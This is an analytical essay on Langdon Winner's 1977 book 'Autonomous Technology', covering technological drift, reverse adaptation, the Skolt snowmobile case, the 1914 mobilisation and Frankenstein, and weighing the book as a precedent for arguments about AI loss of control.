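# Langdon Winner's "Autonomous Technology" (1977) and its use as a precedent for AI loss of control

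## Winner's question in 1977 and his account of undirected change

Langdon Winner's *Autonomous Technology* (1977) is a study of the belief that technology has escaped human direction. Winner, a political theorist, traced this belief through novels, philosophy and social science from the early nineteenth century onward and asked how much of it was true. He found the problem mostly in large systems that join people and machines. The subject has returned with artificial intelligence (AI). Some researchers fear a loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop AI systems. Others describe gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and the state. Winner wrote about factories, power supply, weapons programmes and snowmobiles decades before these arguments, so the book's value as a precedent depends on the mechanisms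 he described.

### From Berkeley to Ellul

Winner studied political theory at the University of California, Berkeley, during the 1960s disputes over civil rights and the Vietnam War. As he remembered it, the university's leaders had defined it as a vast mechanism for research, training and social service. He dated his interest in technology to December 1964, when Mario Savio, a leader of the student Free Speech Movement, spoke on the steps of Sproul Hall shortly before demonstrators occupied the building. In *Mario Savio's speech before the FSM sit-in*, Savio (1964) took up a comparison between the university and a business firm. If the university's president, Clark Kerr, was the manager, then the faculty were employees and the students were raw material. Savio said there came a time when the operation of "the machine" was so odious that people had to put their "bodies upon the gears and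 upon the wheels" and make it stop. Winner heard a contradiction in those words, which later events brought out, that people must sometimes oppose institutions they also have considerable affection for.

The theory came from Jacques Ellul, a French sociologist whose book *The Technological Society* appeared in French in 1954 and in English in 1964. Ellul wrote about *la technique*, by which he meant all the rational and efficient methods used in every field of human activity. He held that technique had become autonomous, governed by its own laws, and that people had lost their autonomy as a result.

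Winner reconstructed the argument as resting on three conditions: people everywhere want technical improvements, organised professions exist to produce them, and existing devices and methods supply the material for new combinations. When these hold, technique expands whatever any individual decides, because someone will find the next step. The anthropologist A. L. Kroeber had similarly argued that if neither Bell nor Gray had worked out the telephone in 1876, someone else would have done so within a year or two. Winner found the same reasoning in the physicist Werner Heisenberg's recollections of August 1945. Having just learned of Hiroshima along with other captured German scientists, Heisenberg consoled himself that if Otto Hahn had not discovered uranium fission, Fermi or Joliot might have done so a few years later.

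Winner thought Ellul was wrong to treat science and technique as the same thing, and wrong to describe discovery as a smooth accumulation of results when historians of science had found conflict and abrupt changes of direction. He also thought Ellul failed to distinguish laboratory research from the practical use of discoveries. But he kept Ellul's question and called Ellul's book the starting point for his own.

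### What the label covers

Winner used "autonomous technology" as a general label for every view that "technology is somehow out of control by human agency". The label is deliberately broad, covering the claim that innovation has its own momentum, the claim that large systems grow without anyone steering them, and the complaint of individuals who feel dwarfed by equipment they need to live. People can use it without believing these claims. Winner called the idea a "clue" and compared his procedure to working from symptoms towards a diagnosis. Asked whether technology really was out of control, he said that a reasonable answer could address only one specific version of the claim at a time.

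Winner argues that experience had begun to contradict the ordinary assumptions that people understand what they have made, that they control it, and that a tool is neutral until someone uses it well or badly. Most people cannot repair the machines they rely on, and officials such as Robert McNamara, the former US defence secretary, had found that enormous technical systems could not do what they were built to do, such as win a war.

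Part of the confusion lay in the word itself. In 1909 Webster's dictionary defined "technology" as the science of the industrial arts; by the 1970s people applied it to almost anything. Winner therefore divided it into four parts:

- **Apparatus** means physical devices, such as tools, machines and weapons.
- **Technique** means skills, methods, procedures and routines. This is much narrower than Ellul's use of the word.
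- **Organization** means technical social arrangements, such as factories, bureaucracies and armies.
- **Network** means a large system that combines people and apparatus across great distances.

In Winner's terms, a generator is apparatus, the routine for starting it is technique, the power company is an organization, and the whole system of stations, lines and staff is a network. Only the generator is a machine, so much of what Winner meant by technology out of control consists of people following procedures.

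Critics had already attacked the idea of runaway technology, and Winner quoted two of them. The political theorist George Kateb scoffed at the idea that machines would develop a will of their own and turn their makers into servants. He attributed it to fear and hatred of the machine, which he thought among the stalest emotions of modern life. Seymour Melman, who studied the American military economy, objected on political grounds to the physicist Ralph Lapp's doubt that the United States could still control its arms-making apparatus. "Men may be captives, but only of other men", Melman wrote. He argued that talk of a Frankenstein weapons system distracted people from identifying the top decision-makers and their methods of control.

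Winner replied that such criticisms made "a great deal of sense". He admitted that his approach was one-sided and that ideas of this kind had sometimes accompanied fascist philosophies. But he argued that the usual ways of discussing politics and technology left important questions hidden, and that starting from the most vivid form of the belief might bring them out. This answers Kateb fairly well, since Winner never claimed that machines have wills. It does not answer Melman, because justifying where an inquiry begins cannot show that, in any given case, nobody is in charge.

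### Why "drift" and not determinism

Technological determinism, the obvious theory for Winner to adopt, holds that technical change follows its own course and fixes the shape of society. In its strong form, he wrote, it rests on two hypotheses: that a society's technical base is the fundamental condition of all its social patterns, and that changes in technology are the most important single source of social change. He thought nobody could prove either, because nobody can separate the effects of technology from those of climate, religion, markets and other possible causes.

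Winner was equally dissatisfied with the reply that society is free to choose. He took from Karl Marx the more modest claim that each generation inherits tools and arrangements it never selected and mostly adapts to them. His example is an oil spill. Aristotle Onassis decided to build a fleet of supertankers, and his designers chose the shape of the hulls. But when a badly built tanker breaks up on the shoals, the accident also results from decades of technical and social change, and it makes little sense to say that "we" chose all that. "When we think back on it", he remarked, "we do not remember having been consulted."

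Winner saw a variety of innovations moving in several directions towards uncertain ends, with only rudimentary institutions to guide them. He proposed to call this technological drift rather than determinism, which suggests a process bound by laws and moving to an inevitable conclusion. Drift is change that accumulates from many narrow decisions and that nobody chose as a whole.

In Winner's account, people develop and apply each technology with a few considerations in mind, usually the job it has to do. The technologies then affect one another and their surroundings in ways that no person or institution anticipated. Users still control their own devices, but hardly anyone has the means to regulate the combined result, except in cases of extreme danger.

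On the American pluralist model, democratic politics ought to correct this, because people perceive their interests, organise around them and fight rival groups for a share of resources. Winner saw that this fails at the first step, since people who do not know that a change will harm them have no reason to organise against it. By the time they find out, the change may be irreversible, and they can ask only for compensation or a redistribution of the benefits. He called this "barndoor closure", after shutting the barn door once the horses have gone. His examples were pollution, noise and the loss of privacy to new information technology.

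As a remedy, political scientists of the time wanted researchers to study the likely effects of new technologies in advance and government to encourage new groups to speak for the people affected. A 1969 report for the National Academy of Sciences observed that no institution had the job of making the strongest possible case against a technological trend, and recommended creating such groups. Winner mocked the plan as a patch on the existing machinery, with "an alarm clock under the pillow".

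One of his reasons is that people cannot foresee everything their actions will lead to. Each action affects many other things and sets off further processes; Nietzsche had said that people see consequences "five steps ahead, perhaps". More research would help people foresee more of the consequences, but never all of them. Winner also thought that many supposedly unforeseen harms were easy to foresee, so he did not rest his case on ignorance. For example, people could have noticed that cities were getting louder and could have limited the noise before it damaged their health.

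His more original reason is that unintended consequences are "not not intended", meaning that the original planners seldom do anything to prevent them. He added that people expect a new technology to do more than its stated job. They count on the unplanned benefits, which they call progress, and in return put up with the unplanned harms. Anyone who had insisted on knowing what the computer would mean for civilised life before allowing its development would have violated this norm. Winner called the pattern "a voluntary determinism". It also explains his doubts about better information, since people who have agreed in advance not to restrain innovation will not use forecasts to restrain it. The 1969 report itself disclaimed any wish to "curb or restrain" technology.

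This account explains well why assessment might be ineffective, but it does not show that assessment must fail, and one of Winner's own examples suggests otherwise. In 1974 and 1975 an international group of molecular biologists suspended part of their research on DNA because of its possible dangers. Winner stressed that the pause was short and that the scientists soon decided existing safeguards were adequate. Still, they had recognised a risk and stopped before any disaster. Winner claimed that important kinds of technical change do not fit the word "chosen", but he did not hold that all technical change is undirected. He invited readers to send him lists of changes that were truly voluntary.

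### The Skolts and the snowmobile

Winner's most detailed case comes from the anthropologist Pertti Pelto, who studied the Skolt Sámi (Winner used the older name, Skolt Lapps) around Sevettijärvi in northern Finland. The Skolts lived by herding reindeer, using skis and dogsleds. In the 1960s a schoolteacher brought in a snowmobile for fishing trips, and the herders soon began using snowmobiles for work. They wanted to herd faster and more efficiently, and snowmobiles let them complete the annual roundup in a single operation.

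They then gave up the winter herding that had kept people and animals in close contact, because they no longer needed it. Tame reindeer went back to the wild, and only an organised drive with snowmobiles could now bring them in. The herds shrank as fertility fell, possibly because the stampedes strained pregnant females. The machines also cost money to buy and run, and many families sold animals to pay for them and eventually left herding. Some became wage labourers, and others were "unemployed", a role unknown in the older culture. Those who adapted well could afford washing machines, telephones and chain saws, which people were coming to regard as needs. Winner writes that a highly egalitarian society became unequal and hierarchical "almost overnight".

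The Skolts' adoption of the snowmobile is a small-scale example of drift. It led to smaller herds, dependence on cash and a division into winners and losers, none of which the Skolts chose or were ever asked to decide on when they chose the snowmobile.

Later research supports the outline of the story but complicates its lesson. In *Logical Adaptation to Modern Technology*, Helander-Renvall described how the Kaldoaivi herding district bought two snowmobiles in 1962, one for each of two herders. Herders in the neighbouring Muddusjärvi district hired men and machines from Kaldoaivi in early 1963, liked the result and bought their own. By the winter of 1963–64 the northern districts had 60 snowmobiles, and a couple of years later they had 335. Wealthy and influential herders switched first. They could afford the machines and could press others to follow, because working on skis became harder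 once the leading herders had stopped. Poorer herders dropped out. Helander-Renvall rejected the determinist reading and pointed to local conditions such as open terrain, a repair garage, a bank willing to lend, and the herders' own knowledge of snow and animals.

Nobody chose the whole outcome, but some people had far more say than others in the steps that led to it, and they gained from the result. Melman's objection applies here even though no one planned the damage. The snowmobile also reached a society that was already changing. Finland had lost the Skolts' original territory to the Soviet Union after the Second World War, and *Changing Work Patterns of the Skolt Sámi*, a study of the Sevettijärvi herders, lists centralisation beside mechanisation among the main causes of cultural change. A comparison with Russia counts against determinism more directly. Stammler argued in *Mobile Phone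 Revolution in the Tundra?* that the snowmobile did not have the same revolutionary impact among reindeer nomads there. The same machine can lead to different results in different places, as one would expect if "drift" is a better word than "determinism".

### The technological imperative

Some changes are conditions that people must meet before a device will work, rather than side effects. Winner called this the technological imperative and wrote that "technologies are structures whose conditions of operation demand the restructuring of their environments". He added that there was nothing occult about it.

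The conditions may be instrumental, as when an apparatus is useless without other equipment and trained staff, or economic, as when it needs energy, materials and labour. New techniques can even create scarcities, as when heart transplants created a shortage of donor hearts.

A person buys a car to travel, but it is of little use unless other people manufacture parts, repair engines, supply fuel and build highways, and each of those activities has its own requirements. Anyone who wants the end and has chosen the means must therefore supply "the entire set of means to the means". Stopping halfway wastes what has already been spent, so there is always a reason to take the next step. Winner borrowed a larger example from the historian David Landes. Textile machinery in the industrial revolution needed steam engines, which needed coal and iron. Moving these goods required railways and steamships,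 which needed more coal and iron.

With electricity the pressure is moral as well. Once people depend on electrical apparatus for basic activities, a power failure threatens discomfort, suffering or death, and anyone who questions the need for more electricity looks malicious or mad. Winner wrote that we must then build as many power plants as the need requires. This plausibly describes how planners and the public reason, but it overstates the logical necessity. The imperative depends on how much electricity is needed, and it is persuasive largely because people treat that amount as settled. The amount varies with the price of electricity, the efficiency of appliances and which uses people would give up, so even a dependent society has choices about how much to generate and how.

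People may also accept a technology without knowing what they have agreed to, because its requirements often become clear only after its adoption, so "even the most clear-sighted choices may be blind ones". Sometimes the adaptation comes first, as when governments that want to industrialise study countries that have already done so and remake their own institutions in advance. Winner thought the same was true of any serious commitment. He compared having a technology to having a child, except that the conditions a technology imposes are more routinised and more extensive.

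In all these examples people still have a purpose, such as travel or light, and the imperative governs only what they must do to achieve it. Winner found a more troubling claim in the work of the economist John Kenneth Galbraith, who argued that modern industry needs so much capital, specialisation and long-range planning that it becomes unresponsive to any ends except its own survival and growth. If that is right, the means begin to affect the purposes as well, which Winner called reverse adaptation.

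## How technical systems come to set their own ends

Winner accepted that people sometimes use technology as a set of tools, but he called this "the exception rather than the rule". In the tool view, which most people hold, a person starts with an end in mind, compares the available means, picks one, uses it in the established way and judges the result against the original end.

Winner's main reason is that hardly anyone takes part in the whole sequence. Consumers of electricity, for example, take part only at the last stage. They do not set the power company's goals, choose among designs or run the plant, so he called their role "utilization" and kept the word "use" for the full sequence. Employees take part at an earlier stage, where equipment and staff have to work together. He found important cases of reverse adaptation at this stage. He defined reverse adaptation as "the adjustment of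 human ends to match the character of the ...".

The claim that technical systems set their own ends is weaker than it may sound, since Winner pointed out that even Ellul thought people wanted, thought and decided at every step. In Winner's comparison, the car still has a driver, but the relationship between car and driver is "problematic" and sometimes differs from what one would expect on the ordinary view of tools.

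### Efficiency and measurement

In individuals, reverse adaptation means applying to the rest of life the standards that are sensible for an assembly line: efficiency, speed and precise measurement. One of Winner's examples is the fashion for speed reading. A reader who counts words per minute has no reason to follow Nietzsche's advice to take a walk and think over what they have found. Mars Hill Audio's introduction to Winner's book quotes the sociologist Robert K. Merton on the same reversal: technique turns means into ends, and "know-how" takes on an ultimate value.

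Winner thought this happened in two ways, one of them psychological. Kenneth Keniston, who studied alienated young people, wrote of a "technological ego" that puts problem-solving, work and measurement ahead of playfulness, fantasy and feeling. People who have to be efficient at work carry the habit into everything else. Winner found it hard to see how this could be otherwise in the long run, though he did not call it inevitable.

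Technical systems also come to set their own ends through institutions, which tend to present every decision as a choice among means. A general aim, such as communicating, then becomes a demand for particular equipment, such as a telephone and the whole network behind it. Winner remarked that each time he switched on his electric typewriter, he voted for everything the New York power company Consolidated Edison did.

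Measurement can also change ends, because any measuring technique registers some things and ignores others. The College Entrance Examination Board ran multiple-choice tests for American students applying to college. A computer scored the pencil marks that students made during a four-hour examination, so the tests did not measure writing. According to Winner, many high-school seniors spent most of their time practising the skills that were likely to come up, and people worried that writing was getting worse. In 1976 Albert G. Sims, a vice-president of the Board, passed on what teachers were saying: unless the Board required writing, schools would not value it and teachers would not demand it. The test was supposed to show what students had learned, and schools had begun to teach what the test could show. (AI researchers call such a measurable stand-in a proxy goal.)

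This is one of Winner's clearest examples, because the original end is easy to tell from the measure and the change in behaviour is easy to see. It also shows that people can notice the problem and try to correct it. But the correction proposed in the *New York Times* report that quoted Sims was another test, this one of writing, which suggests how much influence testing already had over teaching.

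### From planning to the control of ends

In large systems, the process starts with interdependence. Winner had in mind networks, such as energy, food or transport systems, in which a failure in one part disrupts the others. Their managers need to know that fuel, labour and orders will arrive on time, so they plan, which here means bringing uncertain outside conditions under control. A system whose managers cannot plan may fail at its job or even collapse.

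Customers, voters and legislators are outside conditions too. They may stop wanting the product, or want something the system cannot easily supply. The purpose that once guided the system then becomes another source of uncertainty, and the people who run the system have a reason to manage that purpose as they manage the fuel supply. Winner described this as treating ends as an "input" like any other. This is irrational if rationality means fitting means to ends, but very rational if it means making the parts of a system work together.

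Winner often wrote as though systems wanted or decided things. He explained that by systems he meant "large sociotechnical aggregates with human beings fully present, acting, and thinking", and that he was attributing the behaviour to the aggregate. He then described five patterns in this behaviour.

**Controlling markets.** In theory, customers and suppliers discipline a firm by bargaining with it. Galbraith had listed three ways for a large firm to escape this, illustrating them with companies such as General Motors and U.S. Steel. The firm can buy its supplier, which replaces bargaining with an internal transfer, grow big enough to dictate prices to smaller firms, or sign long contracts that fix prices and amounts in advance.

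**Controlling regulators.** Railroads, oil companies and public utilities had gained influence over the agencies meant to regulate them. Winner thought the best examples were public bodies, such as the Army Corps of Engineers, that could "write their own tickets".

After landing men on the Moon, the US space agency NASA looked for a new mission. It proposed a space shuttle, a new type of aircraft, voyages to Mars, Venus and Jupiter, and colonies in space. Winner thought each proposal rested on the same argument, that the country should not let the great team of people and equipment break up. He suggested as a general rule that if society thinks a system is important, and the system needs a new purpose to survive, society will support that purpose whatever its objective value. The rule is too strong as stated, because Winner's similar cases included the American supersonic airliner, which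 Congress stopped funding in 1971.

**Propagating needs.** Companies use advertising and product design to make people want what they can supply. Winner argued that the resulting needs are not independent of the system and so cannot serve as an outside check on it. He did not call them false, since a person who feels he must have an automatic garage door opener really does feel it. He granted that people's needs have always depended on their society and its technology, but claimed, without offering any measurement, that deliberate manipulation was now much greater than in any earlier period.

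When growth slows, an organisation can find a crisis to publicise, such as a threat or a shortage. Winner wrote that if Congress lost interest in new weapons, the Department of Defense could always produce intelligence showing a "gap" in just that area. This worked best when the military on another continent was doing the same, since each could point to the other. A shortage may be real, but the organisation often has nearly all the information about it, and outsiders cannot easily ask what the alternatives are.

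Some organisations combined the patterns, in what Winner called "double reverse adaptations". Power companies, for example, spent millions advertising luxury appliances that used a lot of electricity while warning the public of an energy crisis.

Winner admitted that most of these stories were already familiar. He added a single explanation for them, that people who run large interdependent systems try to control whatever they depend on. A simpler explanation, that companies want profits and officials want to keep their jobs and budgets, covers many of the same facts. A small firm with no complicated technology may also advertise and lobby. To show that size and interdependence matter, we would need evidence that large technical systems do these things more, or do them even when nobody stands to gain personally.

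### The test Winner did not run

Winner did not think the five patterns were universal. He accepted that people sometimes do choose an end and then find means to achieve it, and that the two processes sometimes mix. He also did not claim that reverse adaptation was inherently wrong. He hypothesized that it would become a more important way of deciding what is done as large systems came to dominate more of social life.

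Winner compared this with the traditional view, in which society gives the orders and technical systems carry them out, and saw that the two views led to different predictions. He wrote that one conceivable test was to work out how much of the US federal budget, or of consumers' yearly spending, reflected each process. He thought it important to find out which view was more accurate, but said this was not his present purpose and went on developing the theory.

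The test would be harder than he made it sound. A budget records that the government bought a bomber, but both views can explain the purchase. A researcher would need to know the system's original purpose, who first proposed the new project, and whether anyone outside the organisation had found a need for it. They would also need a rule for telling reverse adaptation from ordinary learning, since people often change their aims for good reasons after seeing what a technology can do.

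Winner chose examples that illustrated his patterns, so they cannot show how common the patterns are. A fair sample would include agencies that closed once they had done their work and funding requests that legislators refused. Because his hypothesis is about an increase, a researcher would also have to compare different periods. Without such work, the five patterns show that reverse adaptation is possible and what it looks like, but not that it usually prevails.

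### Technocracy without technocrats

For Winner, technocracy exists when a whole society experiences reverse adaptation and the technological imperative as an "overwhelming necessity". The word usually means rule by technical experts, but Winner thought that researchers who had looked for such a ruling group, and found mixed evidence, were looking for the wrong thing. He focused instead on the kind of decision that any intelligent person in power would have to make, given accurate information about the country's existing technical systems.

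Technocracy in this sense does not require special training. Senators and voters can see that jobs, the economy and the supply of goods depend on the power grid or the aircraft industry, and they conclude that these systems must be supported. Politicians regard this as realism. On Winner's account, the choice of problems and much of the range of solutions are therefore settled before any real political debate.

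One of Winner's own cases fits his argument badly. While he was writing, it came out that the Lockheed Aircraft Corporation had paid millions of dollars in bribes to officials in Japan and the Netherlands to sell its planes. Winner commented that anyone listening to the earlier debates would have taken the purchases for a free expression of public purpose. But if technical necessity had made the decision obvious, Lockheed would not have needed to bribe anyone, so the case is evidence of corruption by people who knew what they wanted.

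Marxists would object that what looks like necessity is the power of the ruling class. Winner replied that whoever was in control, whatever their class origins, would have to take "approximately the same steps" to maintain and extend the technology. He tried to show this with the example of the Russian Revolution. In 1918 Lenin called on the new Soviet state to study and teach the Taylor system, an American method of analysing workers' movements and cutting out the unnecessary ones. He also accepted that modern industry needed strict discipline and the authority of engineers. But he expected workers to take turns at running things, because he believed capitalism had simplified administration so much that anyone who could read and do arithmetic could manage it.

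Winner thought this was a mistake, since advanced technology had multiplied specialised jobs. He judged that, more than half a century later, the Soviet Union had done remarkably well by standards that apply to any industrial state, such as productivity and military security, but had completely failed to abolish classes or give workers control. The change of ownership had made surprisingly little difference to how people worked.

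Winner also said it would be absurd to blame technology alone, and pointed to war, economic crisis, factional conflict and the leaders' personalities as other causes. Lenin admired the Taylor system and wanted it, so his decision to adopt it cannot show that a ruler who disliked it would have had to do the same.

Winner disagreed with Ellul about the state. Ellul had argued that separate technical systems would become more and more connected, as electrical networks had, until only the state could coordinate them all, with the help of a small technical elite. Winner agreed that each system tends to extend its control. But he pointed out that just before the final unification there would be many large systems, whose managers would want to control their own conditions and have the power to resist a superior. He therefore expected power to be dispersed among the systems. Their managers would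 ask the state for money and favourable laws without handing over their affairs, so the systems would have more control over the state than it had over them. This prediction follows from his theory of reverse adaptation, so it can be no more certain than that theory.

### The loss of agency

In Winner's account, a technical system can run with nobody in charge and nobody who understands the whole. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes had argued that people know best the things they make themselves. Winner thought modern technology had made this false, because each specialist understands a small part and has to take the rest on faith. Electronics made the problem worse, because transactions that clerks once handled step by step now took place out of sight inside computers. A person can fly without knowing how an airline works, but the ignorance begins to matter when something goes wrong.

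Winner's first example is the American bombing of North Vietnam. A study by the Institute for Defense Analysis concluded that by July 1966 the bombing had had "no measurable direct effect" on Hanoi's ability to support the war in the South at its current level. Military intelligence was good at counting destroyed bridges and roads but did not systematically examine whether the damage reduced the enemy's ability or will to fight. As with the school tests, people measured what was easy to measure. The analysts discovered the failure, but they then recommended an electronic barrier that the United States would have to keep improving as the North Vietnamese learned to overcome it.

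Winner's most dramatic example is from 1 August 1914. Kaiser Wilhelm II had ordered the German army to mobilise, which set off the Schlieffen plan for a rapid attack on France before turning against Russia. Each of the 40 army corps needed 6,010 railway cars in 140 trains, and as many trains again for supplies. Later that day a message from London suggested that Britain might keep France neutral. The Kaiser told his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to stop the advance in the west. Moltke answered that "it cannot be done", because the arrangements had taken a year to complete and nobody could change them now. Winner argues that the Kaiser knew only how to start the mechanism, and that starting it was in practice irreversible.

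Winner added that the historian Barbara Tuchman, from whom he took the story, had pointed to evidence that the plan could have been halted, but he did not say what the evidence was. Chicago Boyz (2018), a blog that quotes Tuchman's account at length, explains that it came from General von Staab, the head of the railway division. Moltke had not consulted Staab, who learned of the conversation only after the war, took it as an insult to his department, and wrote a book full of charts to prove Moltke wrong. According to HistoryNet, Staab argued in 1925 that he could have moved four armies, a million men, to the east in ten days.

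Staab had a reputation to defend, and nobody could test his calculation. Moltke was worried about supplies as well as trains. HistoryNet also claims that a careful plan for an attack in the east already existed, but the historian Oliver Stein contradicts this in 1914-1918-online's *Armaments and War Planning in Their Political Dimensions*. Stein writes that Moltke had cancelled the plan for a large eastern deployment in 1913, which in effect prevented Germany from fighting Russia without first fighting France. He adds that the political leaders had explicitly approved the military's planning and so voluntarily submitted to its authority. If Stein is right, Germany lacked an alternative in 1914 largely because of a decision Moltke himself had made the year before.

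The Kaiser also had some power. Historydraft's *Wrong Information* reports that he refused to let the army enter Luxembourg until he received a telegram from his cousin, King George V. The telegram made clear that there had been a misunderstanding about British neutrality, and the Kaiser then told Moltke to do as he wanted. So the Kaiser could order a delay, but he could not judge whether his general was right about the trains. The episode supports Winner's argument about leaders' ignorance more than it supports the idea of a machine that nobody could stop.

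Large organisations also make it hard to decide who is to blame. Winner described a presidential panel that studied the Department of Defense in the late 1960s and often could not find out where important decisions had been made. He also discussed the trials of Adolf Eichmann and Lieutenant William Calley. Eichmann, who organised the trains that took Jews to their deaths, claimed to be a "small cog" in a vast system. Calley's lawyers said much the same about his part in the massacre of civilians at My Lai in Vietnam, while his superiors said they could not have known what was happening in the field. Winner observed that people were using both closeness to the killing and distance from it as excuses.

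Courts convicted both men, so the excuse does not always work. But Winner also feared that complex systems weakened the sense of responsibility that stops some people from doing harm in the first place. He cited a retired general's observation that, in war games, officers whose weapons killed at a distance were much more willing to use enormous firepower. This was one man's impression, and Winner said he knew of no rigorous studies. He also doubted that teaching ethics to engineers would help much if they then went to work in organisations that made responsible conduct impossible. And he noted that officials could deliberately exploit the confusion over responsibility through "plausible deniability", by arranging in advance not to receive information they would later have to answer for.

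The last step in Winner's argument concerns computer programs. A. L. Samuel, who had written a checkers program, argued that computers do only what people instruct them to do. Minsky (1961), in *Steps toward Artificial Intelligence*, agreed that this was true "in a sense", but explained that a programmer who does not know how to solve a problem can have the machine search through many possible solutions. In the passage Winner quoted, Minsky said Samuel's point does not imply that the programmer fully knows what will happen, or has full responsibility and credit for it. The programmer might set up an evolutionary system whose limits are unclear to him and "possibly incomprehensible".

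Minsky was mainly interested in what incomprehensible programs might achieve. Winner asked what would stop such a program from "developing a lethal edge", and answered that the programmer certainly would not. He added that if the programmer cannot claim full credit for the program's successes, nobody can hold him fully responsible for the damage it does.

Winner gave no example of a program that had caused harm in this way, and the passage is no more than about a page of a long book. He did identify a real difference between following instructions and being predictable. His conclusion about responsibility is weaker, because a programmer who cannot foresee what a program will do may still know that he cannot, and can be blamed for running it anyway.

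## Responsibility, remedies and critics, 1977 to the 1990s

The last chapter of *Autonomous Technology* considers what makers owe to the things they make. Winner expected readers to complain that his whole inquiry was Frankensteinian, and he answered by asking whether they meant the book or the film. In the films, the scientist's assistant steals a criminal's brain and the monster goes on a rampage. Neither the assistant nor the criminal's brain appears in Mary Shelley's novel, which Winner read as the story of a maker who abandons his creation.

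### Victor Frankenstein's neglect

Winner found *Frankenstein* useful because its artificial being can explain his own position. Victor Frankenstein brings his creature to life, panics and runs out of the room. The creature finds him in bed, smiles and tries to speak, and Victor runs away again. When they next meet, more than two years later, the creature has learned to talk by eavesdropping on a family, taught himself to read, and found Victor's diary of the experiment in his coat pocket.

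The creature promises to be docile if Victor does his duty towards him, and threatens to kill Victor's friends if Victor does not. The creature would rather have lived among people, but both agree it is too late for that, so Victor promises to build him a companion. Halfway through the work, Victor realises that this second creature has promised nothing and that the two might have children. He tears her to pieces, and the first creature later kills Victor's bride.

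Winner argues that Victor Frankenstein's fault was to make something powerful without thinking about its place among people. He reads the novel as a story about things "created but not in a context of sufficient care". Two beliefs blinded Victor, first that his creation would be perfect and later that it was a disaster nobody could do anything about. Each belief gave him a reason not to look after it, since a perfect creation would not need care and a hopeless one could not benefit from it.

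This reading is generous to the creature. Winner wrote that the creature caused a young boy's death unintentionally, but in the novel he tells the boy that he will be his first victim, strangles him and plants evidence on a servant. Neglect may explain the creature's hatred, but readers can't tell from the story whether care would have prevented it. Victor is also the creature's only maker, and he knows what he has done. Winner thought Victor's problems had become those of a whole culture, yet his own account of large organisations had shown how hard it can be to find out who made a decision. The parable therefore leaves open who counts as the maker of a large system such as a power grid.

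### Epistemological Luddism

Winner offered some remedies but distrusted them. He thought that the people a technology affects should help plan and control it, that technologies should be easy to change and understandable to non-experts, and that people should prefer those that leave them less dependent. He then admitted that these proposals had "overtones of utopianism". In his view, existing technologies already occupied the space and used the resources, and nobody knew how to build a really different set. The counterculture of the late 1960s, he added, had changed its clothes, music and drugs but left the technological structures of life alone.

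So he proposed a way of learning instead. The chemist Glenn Seaborg had written that technology is a human construction, which people can tear down or modify at will. Winner called this "almost pure fantasy", because people add to real technologies and hardly ever dismantle them, but he thought it worth trying as a method of inquiry. He named the method epistemological Luddism: disconnecting a technology for a time, by agreement, in order to learn what it does to people. It has four steps:

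1. A group picks a technology, such as the car, the television or the telephone, and agrees in advance to do without it for a time.
2. The members record what happens to them. Winner expected something like an addict's withdrawal, and he wanted them to treat the needs, habits and discomforts that emerged as "prime data".
3. From these records they work out how their lives and relationships depend on the device.
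4. They decide whether to take it back, and on what terms.

Reformers could disconnect crucial links in a factory, school or public agency and study the results. Winner conceded that these would probably include "chaos and confusion". He thought the most significant experiments required no direct action, since people could refuse to repair systems as they broke down. Cities were spending heavily to prop up failing freeways, water supplies, power systems and sewers, and they counted the spending as growth. He suggested that it might be better to "let dying artifice die" and look for something new.

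Winner said that he was not proposing to take a sledgehammer to anything and did not advocate any act that would endanger life or safety. According to him, even the original Luddites, the textile workers who broke machines during the industrial revolution, had sensibly asked whether a machine improved the product and whether it improved the work. As far as he could tell, nobody had ever been an epistemological Luddite, except perhaps the social critic Paul Goodman on occasion.

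Winner's option of not repairing things is hard to reconcile with his promise about safety. A household can give up television for a month at little risk, but a city that lets its water supply or sewers fail will make people ill. A few pages earlier, Winner had written that people who rely for their existence on systems they do not understand or control "are not at liberty to change those systems". The method is therefore safest when people depend little on a technology, but they also learn least from giving up such a technology.

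The results would also need careful interpretation. Someone who spends a month without a telephone while everyone else still has one learns how hard it is to stop using it, but not what life would be like in a town organised without telephones. Still, Winner mainly wanted people to see what they depended on, and a month might be enough for that.

### Sleepwalking

The experiment is worthwhile only if people do not already know what their technologies do to them, and Winner was sure that they did not. In 1977 he wrote that "somnambulism (rather than determinism)" was typical of the politics of technology on the left, right and centre alike. Winner (1986) developed the idea in the essay collection *The Whale and the Reactor*, where he called it technological somnambulism, meaning that people sleepwalk through technical changes that reshape life, without noticing or debating them.

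He attributed it mainly to faith in progress and to a habit of dividing technology into making, which concerns only engineers, and use, in which a person picks up a tool and then puts it down. Neither category covers how a device changes what people do around it. In one of his examples, a man driving down a street sees a neighbour on foot and wants to invite him to dinner. He honks, which startles the neighbour, and shouts his invitation. The neighbour cannot hear him, the car behind starts honking, and the driver has to move on. Knowing how cars work or what the traffic laws are would not help anyone understand what went wrong.

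Television is a larger example. None of its developers meant it to be a babysitter, and a prediction in the 1930s that people would watch seven hours a day would have seemed absurd. By the 1980s, surveys suggested that Americans watched about that much. Viewers who turn off their own sets still hear other people talk about television. Winner called such technologies "forms of life", borrowing a phrase from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, because people can scarcely imagine living without them.

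Winner's idea of somnambulism adds to his account of drift the point that people seldom ask for institutions to guide technical change because they do not see it as something to decide. He preferred the word to "determinism" because it leaves room for choice, since a sleepwalker can wake up. But the word also suggests that everyone is equally asleep, whereas he had recognised in 1980 that people come to decisions about technology with unequal power and awareness.

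### From legislation to artifacts

Winner distinguished two ways of treating technology as a political problem. The usual approach holds that technology needs legislation, and relies on the forecasts and interest-group bargaining he had already criticised. He favoured treating technology as legislation in itself, because it sets the conditions under which people live, as a constitution does. He wrote that Americans had responded to this kind of lawmaking as if the founding fathers had slept through the Philadelphia convention of 1787. He concluded that different ideas of political life need different technologies, and that people who want a democracy should build systems of energy, transport and production that are compatible with one.

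In 1977 Winner also held that the fact that people use a technology at all "far outweighs" how they use it. "Do Artifacts Have Politics?", his 1980 essay in the *Modern Technology* issue of *Daedalus*, gave design much more weight. By "politics" he meant arrangements of power and authority, and he made two separate claims about them.

**A design can settle a dispute.** Robert Moses built many of New York's roads, parks and bridges between the 1920s and the 1970s. About two hundred low overpasses crossed Long Island's parkways. Some had only nine feet of clearance at the curb, and buses were twelve feet tall. Relying on Robert Caro's 1974 biography, Winner wrote that Moses had the bridges built low to keep buses off the parkways, which would make it harder for poor and black New Yorkers, who usually travelled by bus, to reach his public park at Jones Beach.

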